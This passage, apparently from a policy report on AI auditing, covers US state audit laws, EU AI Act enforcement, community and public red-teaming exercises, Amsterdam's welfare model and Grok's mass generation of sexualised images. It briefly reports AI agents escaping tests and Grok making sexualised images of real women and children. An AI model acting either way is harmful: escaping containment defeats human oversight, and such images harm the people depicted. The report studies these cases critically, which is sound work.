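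The Act contains no procedure for repeating an auditor's work and no penalty for auditors who do poor work. It penalizes developers, and only the attorney general can sue them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation, including failure to have an audit, and $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit with moderate assurance costs $1 million or more, so a first fine for skipping an audit might be no higher than the price of the audit. Bad publicity would probably worry a large developer more than the fine.

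The Act would not help the housing claimants in the fraud-tool example. The vendor is too small for the audit requirement. The model company might be large enough, but its auditor would be looking for catastrophes and have no reason to examine stopped housing payments. Members of the public will be able to report critical safety incidents to the state, but the state must review only developers' reports and "may" review the others.

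### California: designated auditors without a required audit

California has started with the auditors. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a system for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs), and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. SB 813 explicitly does not require anyone to hire an IVO or have an audit, and a press release from the bill's author, the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls the framework voluntary. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) nevertheless refers to the state's "new audit requirements".

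The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria for designating an IVO and the procedures for suspending one. The text sets no deadline for designating the first IVO. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, employs people with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the companies it assesses.

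An IVO may accept reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. This rules out the most direct way to pressure the IVO, but, as in Illinois, the company can still choose who assesses it.

Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes to its governance, funding and application details. It does not have to report what it found, so legislators may not learn from these reports whether California's AI systems are safe. The agency can suspend or remove an IVO for misrepresentation, poor records or conduct that casts doubt on its competence, but SB 813 doesn't require anyone to repeat a sample of its tests.

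Companies might still want an audit to show to customers or to a court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor examined it under a standard identified through SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Suppose the benefits office were in California and a claimant sued the fraud tool's vendor. The vendor could present its audit as evidence that it had been careful, but the claimant's lawyer could reply that the auditor never looked at people with irregular wages.

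That seems a reasonable compromise, because vendors would look for the easiest auditor if an audit guaranteed victory in court, and would have one less reason to commission an audit if it counted for nothing. The wording is not limited to audits by IVOs, so another auditor who used an identified standard could presumably provide the same benefit.

### How civil society lost its seats

An earlier version of SB 813 would have given people outside the industry a vote. A draft included in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, would have created a seven-member California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission. Its members would have been one representative each of a larger AI business, a smaller AI business, civil society and workers, plus an accountant, an academic, and the attorney general or a deputy.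 The bill became law without the commission.

| Subject | July draft | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criteria for IVOs | The commission | The Government Operations Agency |
| Civil society and workers | One seat each, with the Assembly Speaker and the Senate Rules Committee choosing the members | The agency consults them "as appropriate" |
| Working groups | No guaranteed places | Must include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts |
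| Safety standards | The commission develops minimum and advanced standards | The agency identifies and considers existing ones |
| What an IVO must be able to judge | Whether a system goes well beyond the legal minimum | What risks a system poses |
| People affected by AI | Advanced standards must take "affected populations" into account | No equivalent wording |

Civil society and workers would have had only two of the seven votes, too few to pass a standard on their own. But they would have served four-year terms, and the commission would have had to hear them even when their views were inconvenient. Under the final text, the agency could consult them once, or decide that consulting them was not appropriate.

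The California Chamber of Commerce sensibly objected that the commission's seven members couldn't have the expertise to judge standards for fields as different as health care, finance and transport, and that the bill didn't make clear what legal force the standards would have. Working groups are a better way to bring in specialists. It is harder to see why engineers from AI companies, which IVOs will be assessing, should have guaranteed places in these groups while tenants, patients and employees have none.

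### California's register of auditors

AB 1405 applies to more auditors than SB 813 does. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must set up a public register by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may "offer, sell, or conduct a covered AI audit" without registering.

To register, an auditor pays a fee and supplies contact details, a list of the laws it audits under, any certificates it holds, a short description of its services and a written procedure. It doesn't have to pass an exam, and the agency must state that registration is not an endorsement. The register should therefore make auditors easier to find and remove, but it provides little evidence of their competence.

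Registered auditors can't audit their own work, or assign someone to an audit who worked for the client on the same subject within the previous 12 months. Nobody working on an audit may look for a job with the client until it is over. An earlier version of the rules would have stopped auditors from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards. Without that wait, an auditor could treat a developer leniently and apply to work there soon after the audit ends. Licensed accountants can meet most of these requirements by following their own profession's rules.

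The audit report must describe what the auditor didn't assess and any important gaps in the evidence or access. That would help a city considering the fraud tool, but the report goes to the vendor, and AB 1405 does not require the vendor to publish it. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which may investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. The auditor's own employees are the most likely to report misconduct, since few outsiders will see the work. AB 1405 forbids auditors to punish employees for doing so.

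The agency estimated that running an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The final law lets the agency set fees to cover reasonable costs, but if only a few dozen auditors register, the fees could be high enough to keep small non-profits out.

### Whether people who test AI unasked must register

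AB 1405 does not mention academics, journalists or charities, so whether they must register depends on two definitions. An "AI auditor" is a person, partnership or corporation that assesses AI "on behalf of a third party". A "covered AI audit" assesses internal controls, processes or systems that a company has put in place for its AI and needs in order to comply with state law.

Most testing that nobody requested appears to fall outside both definitions. A journalist who sends a chatbot 1,000 questions and publishes the answers has no client and is studying the chatbot's outputs, not the company's internal controls. The same is true of an advice charity that looks for patterns in the letters of people it helps.

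Some cases are less clear. California requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. A children's charity that tests one of these chatbots by writing to it as a distressed teenager is arguably assessing a system that the company needs in order to comply with state law. The charity has no client, so it isn't an "AI auditor", but the ban on unregistered audits applies to any "person". A university laboratory that ran the same test for a trade union would also be working on behalf of a third party. SB 813's definition of AI auditors expressly includes academic institutions and non-profits, which makes it harder to argue that legislators had only commercial firms in mind.

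AB 1405 probably doesn't require the charity to register. Many of its rules assume that the auditor has a relationship with the company, since they require the auditor to give the company a report and forbid it to look for a job there. AB 1405 also sets no specific penalty for auditing without registering. But a small charity might not want to test that interpretation in court, especially if the company it had criticised sent a threatening letter.

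Loose descriptions of the law could discourage people too. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* says that AB 1405 prohibits any unregistered person or company from conducting "an AI audit", but the actual ban is much narrower. The agency could settle most of this uncertainty before 2029 by adopting a regulation confirming that unpaid, uninvited testing is exempt.

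### Proposals in Virginia and Congress

Virginia has not yet decided whether to license auditors. HB 797 directs a legislative commission on technology to study how a state agency could license IVOs and to recommend legislation, according to the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that has advised legislators on such bills. Legislators could have a bill to consider in early 2027.

The draft Great American AI Act would combine more of the four tasks. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it for discussion in June 2026. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, large frontier developers would have to retain a licensed IVO twice a year. The IVO would check compliance and, unlike in Illinois, judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards were adequate. A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the IVOs, receive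 their results, discipline those that broke the rules and refer possible violations to the attorney general.

As drafted, this is the most complete of the American schemes. Because the audit results would go to the body that licenses the auditors, its staff could compare IVOs and notice if one never found anything wrong. But the developer would still hire the auditor, and the centre would need enough experts to recognise a poor audit. Discussion drafts also tend to change a great deal, as SB 813 did in a single summer.

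### The European Commission's own powers

The European Commission can examine general-purpose models itself, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on them, mostly through its AI Office. The Act requires makers of the most capable models to test them but doesn't require them to hire an outside auditor. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, does require audits of very large online platforms.

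The Commission can demand documents and information from a model company. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also appoint independent experts to do this work, so the company doesn't choose who examines it. It can then require the company to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, far more than the maximum in Illinois.

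Businesses that build on a model can complain to the AI Office about its maker. The fraud tool's vendor could do so if the model company gave it no usable documentation, though the vendor might hesitate to complain about a supplier it depends on. Makers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission's first major cases seem likely to concern AI agents that escaped from tests. The Next Web (2026), in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*, reported in October that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both, possibly that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption puts such tests outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, the Commission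 could act on what a model does after release but not on what it did during earlier tests.

Regulators can make little use of these powers without qualified staff. In 2025 the Commission reported that the AI Office had more than 125 staff, but many of them worked on research funding, innovation policy or other parts of the Act. The number who could examine a frontier model was certainly much smaller. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety testing, so the AI Office has to compete for them with the testing groups and the companies it regulates.

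National authorities, not the Commission, will supervise high-risk systems such as the fraud tool when those duties start to apply in December 2027. Governments were supposed to name these authorities by August 2025, but many missed the deadline. The AI Act requires governments to give the authorities enough money and staff, and to report to the Commission every two years on whether they have.

A national authority will be able to demand the vendor's documentation and training data, order corrections and take the tool off the market. Claimants and charities will be able to complain to the authority directly. The authority may have less power over the benefits office, because the Act lets each country decide to what extent its own public bodies can be fined.

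## How communities and civil society test AI systems

A regulator that relies on complaints needs people who can support those complaints with evidence. Claimants and charities can rarely demand a company's documents or look inside its model, so they have found other ways to investigate. Some of these investigations are community assurance in the strict sense, because nobody in authority asked for them. In others, a government or research group organises the test and invites people to take part.

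### Users who find a fault and test it together

Ordinary users sometimes notice a harmful pattern in software during everyday use and start investigating it. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) named this practice in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, which collects 15 cases, involving products from Google Translate to Apple's credit card, and studies four of them closely. Typically someone notices an odd result and tells other people, who suggest and test explanations. The company may then change something, though many of these efforts end before that.

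The best-known case began in September 2020, when a Twitter user posted a screenshot of a video call with a darker-skinned colleague. Twitter's software cropped large pictures to make previews, and the preview showed only the lighter-skinned man who had posted it. He swapped the two halves of the picture and posted it again, and the preview still showed only him.

Thousands of people joined in. One put Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Somebody suggested that the software might be selecting McConnell's red tie over Obama's blue one, so a tester swapped the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. Others changed the background or tried cartoon characters and dogs.

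Changing one thing at a time is good experimental practice, and these strangers did this without a plan or a leader. But readers saw only the tests that people chose to post. Someone who tried 20 pairs of photographs and found nothing interesting probably wouldn't have tweeted about it. One user did run 92 trials, using photographs from a research collection on a plain white background, and the software favoured the Black faces.

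Three Twitter employees, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, then tested the software on a much larger scale for *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021). They joined photographs of celebrities in random pairs, 10,000 for each comparison between two groups, and recorded which person the software centred the crop on. Software with no preference would pick each group about 50% of the time, but this software picked white women over Black men 63.5% of the time. It generally favoured women over men and, by a smaller margin, white people over Black people.

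The users had therefore been right that the software favoured white people, but the most popular threads made it look as if this happened almost every time. Yee and colleagues explain that the software always cropped around the single point it scored highest. A tiny difference in scores could make it choose the same person every time, so the results of repeating the McConnell test applied mainly to that pair of photographs. The preference also depended on the whole picture, and the preference for white men over Black men reversed when the researchers scored each photograph separately.

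Twitter employees also examined a second complaint, that the crops focused on women's bodies instead of their faces. The complaint arose in January 2019, when a preview of a news article cut off the heads of two women but not those of two men. In 100 photographs of each gender, no more than three crops missed the head, usually because of something like the number on a sports shirt. The employees called this check preliminary. Twitter had an obvious stake in the result, but its employees published their code and recommended dropping this kind of cropping altogether.

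The 2019 complaint had attracted only a handful of participants, and Shen and colleagues aren't certain why the later one attracted so many. Popularity is a poor guide to whether a suspicion is correct. For years, small businesses shared their suspicion that the review site Yelp hid good reviews of firms that refused to buy advertising. They brought hundreds of lawsuits and lost. Guests on Booking.com found that a hotel given the lowest mark on every question still scored 2.5 out of 10. Anyone could confirm this in a few minutes, but guests couldn't talk to each other on the site, and the discovery got little publicity.

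### WeAudit: organising the users

Users can't be relied on to find faults by chance, so researchers have tried to give their testing some structure. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a website for testing software that makes pictures from written prompts. Users can compare the pictures from two prompts side by side, browse examples from earlier expert audits, and see which topics other people have neglected. They can then fill in a form to report what they noticed, whom it might harm and what a better result would look like.

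The researchers had 45 university students use it to test Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, in 40-minute sessions. The students submitted 164 reports, about three-quarters of which compared the results of different prompts. One student saw nothing wrong with the pictures of "Pakistani people" until they looked at the pictures of "Indian people", which were of much better quality.

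To check the reports, the researchers recruited 84 other people online. On average, about 80% of these reviewers said they could understand why the person who wrote a report found the pictures harmful. This is a useful check on whether a report makes sense, but it doesn't show whether the generator regularly produced such pictures. Someone would have to run the same prompts many times to find that out.

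In a few cases, the whole research team understood the harm a report described, but most of the reviewers didn't. Deng and colleagues suspect that these reports came from members of minorities who were underrepresented among the reviewers. If so, a majority vote would tend to discard the reports that users are best placed to make. Some of the ten industry practitioners they interviewed thought that discussing disagreements openly would work better.

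Students also covered topics very unevenly. Of the 205 labels they used to identify the affected group, 37% were for race and 32% for gender. Twelve students said that seeing what others had covered nudged them towards neglected topics, but a large gap remained. The expert examples helped students get started, and those who read more of them found problems at a higher rate. But these students often submitted close variations on what they had read, so the examples probably also kept some of them on familiar topics.

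All ten practitioners found the reports useful, but they were imagining how their companies might use them. Nobody measured whether any company fixed more faults as a result.

*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer design in which a person directs the audit while AI agents propose prompts, look for failures in the results, draft the report and combine reports for the company's staff. This should save a lot of tedious work. It could also make the clustering worse if the agents propose similar prompts to everyone, since users are asked to take part because they may think of something the software's makers didn't.

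### Uber drivers who pooled their records

Twitter's users could see only what the software produced, but data-protection law in the UK and the EU also lets people demand a copy of the data an organisation holds about them. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Binns, Stein and colleagues used these requests to study how Uber pays its British drivers. They worked for two years with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that makes the requests on drivers' behalf.

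Uber used to keep a fixed share of each fare, most recently 25%. In early 2023 it began introducing "dynamic pricing", which varies the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately from trip to trip. It also stopped showing drivers what the passenger had paid, and banned them from asking. Drivers suspected that Uber was keeping more, but none could prove it from their own app.

258 drivers shared records of more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Each driver's data arrived as 40 to 45 files, with no trip number linking payments to trips, so the researchers matched them by time. The researchers checked their understanding of the files with drivers and organisers, and held a workshop with 15 drivers to decide what to measure.

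The drivers' advice affected the results. Uber counts working time from when a driver accepts a job, but an employment tribunal had ruled that waiting for a job counts too. Between the year before dynamic pricing and the year after it, average hourly pay fell by 3% after inflation on Uber's definition, from £37.01 to £35.91. On the tribunal's definition, it fell by 14%, from £22.20 to £19.06. These figures are before fuel, insurance and other costs.

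Uber had said that its average share was stable, and Binns and colleagues confirm that the mean stayed at 25%. But the median rose to 29%, and on some trips Uber kept more than half. The mean hardly moved because on other trips Uber paid the driver more than the passenger's whole fare. Uber also tended to take a larger share of expensive trips. Uber's statement and a driver's report of getting £32 of a passenger's £64 were therefore both accurate.

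Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. This doesn't prove that dynamic pricing caused the drop. Drivers said that Uber had recruited many new drivers around the same time, which would mean more waiting for all of them, and passenger demand may have changed. The sample is also small compared with Uber's roughly 100,000 British drivers, and drivers who sign up with a campaigning group may have had more trouble than most.

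The records had gaps. In February 2022, Uber changed the system that produced them, and for the next year the researchers couldn't calculate the company's share of fares. Companies design these files for their own purposes and can change them without considering whether an outsider is tracking a trend.

Uber had no control over the scope of the study or the wording of its conclusions, unlike the AI companies that negotiate terms with their assessors. But the researchers wanted their work to support drivers' campaigns and attended union meetings and protests, so they were not neutral in every sense. They published their code and data, so sceptics can at least redo the calculations.

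An advice charity could try something similar with the invented fraud tool if the benefits office were in the EU. It might help 200 clients request their scores, then compare freelancers with people on a salary. But most of these clients would have come to the charity because their payments had stopped, so even if 150 of them had scored above 70, the charity would learn almost nothing about how often the tool flags people across the city.

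### Public red teaming

Red teaming usually takes place inside a company or under contract with one. In 2023, the non-profit Humane Intelligence and two partners opened it to the public at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people tried to provoke bad answers from eight language models, according to the organisers' summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages* reports that the participants included 220 community college students.

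Competitors found it fairly hard to make the chatbots break their rules and easy to make them state falsehoods. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* reports that judges accepted 76% of the submitted attempts to produce faulty mathematics and 45% of those to produce false legal information. The organisers noted that the most successful tricks, such as asking for a story, looked much like ordinary use. They couldn't compare the products fairly, because some companies had supplied models with little safety training and others had added extra filters. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes the following year's event as "less flashy and more procedural", and its organisers tried to make it resemble a realistic evaluation.

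Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, ran a red teaming challenge with Humane Intelligence and research institutes in nine Asian countries to cover languages and cultures that most tests neglect. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes two rounds, one in person with 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology, and one online with 308 participants. They tested four models, including versions of Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama, without knowing which was which.

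Before testing, each country's experts chose the three kinds of bias that worried them most. Gender was a common choice, but India's experts added caste and South Korea's added physical appearance, both of which a test designed in California might well have left out.

The organisers asked participants to behave like ordinary users instead of attackers. One participant asked the model for a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners, one convicted of gambling, one of drunkenness and one of drug use. The model named the gambler Kok Wei, the drinker Siva and the drug user Razif. Those names suggest a Chinese, an Indian and a Malay man, so the model had matched each ethnic group with a stereotypical vice. A tester who didn't know Singapore would probably have missed the stereotypes.

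Participants in the first round flagged 2,209 answers as biased, and trained annotators agreed in 1,335 cases. In 86% of those, a single prompt had been enough. The annotators agreed more often in regional languages than in English:

| Type of bias | Flagged answers accepted, English | Flagged answers accepted, regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 47.2% | 69.6% |
| Geography or national identity | 48.9% | 64.8% |
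| Race, religion or ethnicity | 55.6% | 63.8% |
| Social and economic status | 46.2% | 66.2% |
| Other concerns particular to a country | 44.3% | 77.3% |
| All types | 49.2% | 67.2% |

These percentages cover only answers that participants had flagged, so they don't measure how many of the models' answers were biased overall. Someone who sent 100 prompts and flagged two answers, both accepted, would have a success rate of 100%.

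IMDA takes the difference between the columns as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, but warns that participants' language skills and other factors may have affected it. The marking may be one of those factors, because staff affiliated with IMDA judged the English answers and a native speaker from each country judged the others. If the IMDA staff were stricter about what counted as a failure, the regional languages would look worse even if the models treated every language alike.

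Some prompts also limited how the model could answer. One participant asked whether a person from Seoul, Jeolla or Gyeongsang was prettiest and insisted on a single answer, and the model chose Seoul. The report suggests that a model may just pick the first option in such a question, which here was Seoul. Asking again with the options in a different order would have been an easy way to test this.

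Developers have since replaced the tested versions of Claude and Llama, so the percentages don't describe the versions people use now. Singapore held another challenge in 2026, in which more than 80 participants from 14 countries looked for leaks of confidential data from AI apps. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports early signs that apps again performed unevenly across languages. Because this challenge tested for data leaks, its results can't show whether developers fixed the biases that the earlier participants found.

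### Tools and test sets for other people to reuse

Organisers can reuse the results of a testing event by turning them into a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that anyone can put to a new model. IMDA planned for this from the start, and gave three points for a fault found with one prompt but only one point for a fault that took three prompts, because single prompts are easier to reuse. The DEF CON organisers released the conversations from their event for similar purposes. A benchmark lets people compare models fairly and repeat the test the next year. But even if developers have never trained on it, a benchmark still reflects the concerns its writers had when they wrote it.

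Other tools let users decide what to test. Shen and colleagues describe ImageNet Roulette, a website where two artists and researchers let the public try their own pictures on a model trained on a famous collection of labelled photographs. Users compared their results on social media.

American labour organisers use a tool called *FairFare* (2025) to collect drivers' records. In one project they recruited 45 drivers, who shared data on 76,625 rides. On average, passengers paid $24.71 and drivers received $13.60 plus $2.82 in tips. The researchers chose which charts to publish partly based on the organisers' requests, to support a campaign for new legislation. That is a reasonable use of a campaigning tool, though legislators might also want to see the charts that were left out. The averages also mix several systems of pay, because Uber doesn't announce all its pricing changes.

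The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, has built an open-source tool called the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance platform. A project team uses it to set out a goal, the claims that would have to be true for the project to meet that goal, and the evidence for each claim. A safety case has much the same structure, but on this platform the goal can also be fairness or clear explanation. The fraud tool's vendor might set fair treatment of freelancers as the goal, claim that the tool wrongly flags them no more often than other people, and attach a test report as evidence.

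Laying out the argument like this makes missing evidence easy to spot. If the vendor published its argument, for example, a claimants' group could see that the vendor had attached no evidence about freelancers. But the platform doesn't test anything, and a neat diagram can include results from a bad test. The people who use the platform will often have built the system themselves, so most of what they produce is first-party assurance done more openly.

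### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare department has tried a system similar to the invented benefits office's. Its Smart Check model picked out applications for social assistance that seemed to need further investigation. According to the city's entry in a public register of algorithms, it trained the model on past applications, using 15 pieces of information about each, and an employee checked the cases the model selected.

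The city built the model, paid for it and decided whether to use it. It also hired outside reviewers, who could assess whether the model did what the city wanted. The Participation Council, an advisory body that represents people on benefits, could question the city's aims, and it opposed the project. Neither the reviewers nor the council could stop it, and the city went ahead with a pilot on live applications.

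The city's early tests had shown bias, and its staff had revised the model to correct it. Some biases, including one against women, remained in the pilot, and the city abandoned the system, according to a summary on the Pulitzer Center's 1619 Education site. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a commentator's article and a weaker source, adds that the model at first unfairly targeted migrants and men, and later Dutch nationals and women. If that is right, the correction moved the bias from some groups to others.

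The pilot gave the city better evidence than old files could, because it used new applications to show how the revised model treated people who were not in its training data. A model trained on past investigations may learn the officials' habits along with any real signs of error.

Besides bias, the system's ineffectiveness was a reason to stop. The Pulitzer Center describes the system in the pilot as neither fair nor effective, so there was little benefit to weigh against the unfairness. After a public records request, the city then gave journalists from Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* several versions of the model and data from real applications, so they could examine the system in far more detail than Twitter's users could. Reporters would probably get much less from a private vendor, which can usually refuse such a request.

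The pilot tested whether the model was fair and useful. People on benefits might reasonably have objected even to a model that was both, so the result doesn't prove that the council had been right all along. Amsterdam deserves credit for asking people on benefits and for publishing an embarrassing result. It might have saved a lot of money by first agreeing with the council on what would be a good enough reason to stop.

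### How users' findings compare with experts'

Several examples suggest that users find harms that experts miss. Shen and colleagues describe how a company's team spent months removing racial and gender bias from software that writes captions for pictures. After the release, users pointed out that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches", a problem the team had not thought of. Deng and colleagues report that when other researchers asked disabled people to review AI-made pictures of disability, the reviewers noticed that the pictures mostly showed sad, lonely people in wheelchairs.

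These stories are persuasive evidence of what users can do, but they are a biased sample. People have more reason to write about faults that experts missed and users caught than about faults that experts fixed before release. None of the studies described here gave users and experts the same system for the same number of hours and counted the faults each group found. Such an experiment would be fairly cheap to run with an image generator, and would be more informative than another collection of cases.

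The Twitter case probably comes closest to a comparison between testing by users and testing by a company. Twitter had said that it tested the software for bias before release, but users raised the alarm. Its employees then measured the bias far more accurately than the users had, and found little support for the complaint about women's bodies. Users spotted what needed investigating, and the employees had the time, photographs and access to work out how large the problem was.

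Local knowledge seems to help most when the harm depends on context, as with the names of the three prisoners. It helps less when a fault appears only across thousands of cases. A freelancer may know that her own payment stopped for a bad reason, but she can't tell whether the fraud tool treats freelancers worse than other people until somebody collects a proper sample. Recruiting more users doesn't guarantee variety, as the students showed by returning to race and gender.

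### The work behind the findings

Community testing takes a lot of labour, much of it unpaid. Students using WeAudit tried an average of five sets of prompts for every report they submitted, and some who submitted few reports produced especially valuable ones. One practitioner thought it would be unfair to pay people only for finished reports, but also worried that paying for time would attract people who only pretended to test. The researchers chose students partly to avoid burdening marginalised communities with an unproven tool, so the study provides little evidence about the people whose experience the tool is meant to draw on.

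Checking the findings can be harder than producing them. IMDA found annotation the most difficult part of its challenge, because annotators had to know both the language and the culture, and they struggled to finish on time. Keeping volunteers interested also takes patience. Of the 45 students, 17 posted a comment when they could keep discussing the reports in their spare time.

Volunteers can also stop testing an AI system at any time, even though the system keeps changing. The Uber drivers' records end in 2024, so learning what share of their fares Uber keeps today would mean persuading hundreds of drivers to request their files again.

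## How outside findings lead to correction

People who test an AI system from outside can find a fault but usually can't fix it. They have to get their evidence to someone who can change the system, or who can make its owner change it. This generally takes five steps:

| Step | What it takes | What commonly stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Credible evidence | A finding that sceptics can check | The sample is too small or one-sided |
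| A recipient with a duty to respond | An office that must read the finding and answer | Nobody has to reply, or each office thinks another one should |
| A power to compel change | Authority over whoever controls the fault | The law covers a different company or product |
| The change itself | A repair, a restriction or withdrawal | The owner fixes only the version that attracted attention |
| A re-check | Someone repeats the original test | The testers have run out of money, data or interest |

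The steps can happen out of order. Bad publicity may persuade a company to fix a fault within days, while a regulator needs months to establish whether the company broke the law. But the company can later reverse a change it made voluntarily.

### Sexualised images made by Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on X, the social network formerly called Twitter. In late December 2025, X users began asking the account to undress women and children in real photographs or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly, so outsiders could collect and count them.

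AI Forensics, a European non-profit, published the first count on 5 January 2026, in Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed* (2026). Two larger counts followed on 22 January. The *New York Times* published one in Conger, Freedman and Thompson's *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026), and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group, published the other in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026).

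| Group | Images examined | How it sorted them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 20,000 from 25 December to 1 January | Google's Gemini model, with a manual check of 100 | 53% showed someone in minimal clothing |
| *New York Times* | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | Two AI models, with a manual check of a selection | At least 41% were sexualised images of women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) | A random 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | AI-assisted analysis | 65% were sexualised images of men, women or children |

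The newspaper estimated a total of 1.8 million by applying its percentage to the 4.4 million images Grok had posted in nine days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH used a total of 4.6 million images over 11 days and arrived at about three million. CCDH also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which implied roughly 23,000 overall.

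The percentages differ partly because the groups used different definitions and dates, but all three imply a very large number of images. In a random sample of 20,000, the sampling error in CCDH's 65% would be less than one percentage point. The estimate for children is less precise because it is based on 101 examples, which are consistent with a total of about 19,000 to 28,000 even if CCDH labelled every image correctly.

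CCDH also counted people in swimwear as sexualised. It did not look at the original photographs or the prompts, or establish who had consented, according to Particle News' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that Grok made at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. This claim presents the middle of a range as its minimum, and a broad research category as a legal one. Still, some of the images were plainly very serious. Bouchaud's manual check found 30 images of young women and girls in minimal clothing, and some of the children Grok depicted appeared to be under five.

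#### What X and the regulators did

Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. By then, X had limited image-making on the social network to paying users. On 14 January, X said that Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing (Holyrood, *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month*). The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January to examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

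The two large estimates can't have caused X's restrictions or Ofcom's investigation, because they came out later. AI Forensics published on the day Ofcom first contacted X, and Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) attributes the case to "widespread reports", which also included complaints from victims and journalists. The Commission acted four days after the estimates appeared, but it had ordered X to preserve documents about Grok two weeks before that. The general outcry probably prompted the investigations. The counts may matter more when regulators decide how serious any breach was.

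Civil society contributed more clearly to the re-checking. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that by 13 and 14 January the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal clothing had fallen below 10%. But Grok's own website and app still produced pictures that were far more explicit, including full nudity. AI Forensics sent images of suspected minors to French regulators and to Point de Contact, a "trusted flagger" whose reports platforms must prioritise. CCDH found that 29 of the 101 images of children it had identified were still on X on 15 January.

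X had therefore fixed the most visible version of the problem, and Ofcom had limited power over the rest. In February, Ofcom concluded that xAI was outside its jurisdiction. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law* (2026) explains that British law limits Ofcom's ability to investigate illegal images made by standalone chatbots. Ofcom could examine how such images spread on X, but not how people made them in Grok's app. It did test Grok on X in February and March, using accounts it controlled, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert.

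Later checks found more problems. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit material still on Grok's platform. Hutchinson's *X continues to host CSAM content* (2026) reports that in September the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found Grok was still producing banned content. Reuters found that Grok made sexualised images even when users said the people shown had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

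Neither regulator has yet decided whether X broke the law. On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content and promised another update before the end of the year. By then, it had also persuaded X to close a gap that let some unverified accounts see pornography. Ofcom says this gap was not directly related to the reports about Grok, so the outcry led indirectly to X fixing a different problem.

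The Commission's case was also still undecided on 3 December, when Vergnolle wrote about it. She reports that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Governments have also taken other action. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in November. An EU ban on AI "nudification" apps, with fines of up to €35 million, took effect in December, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026).

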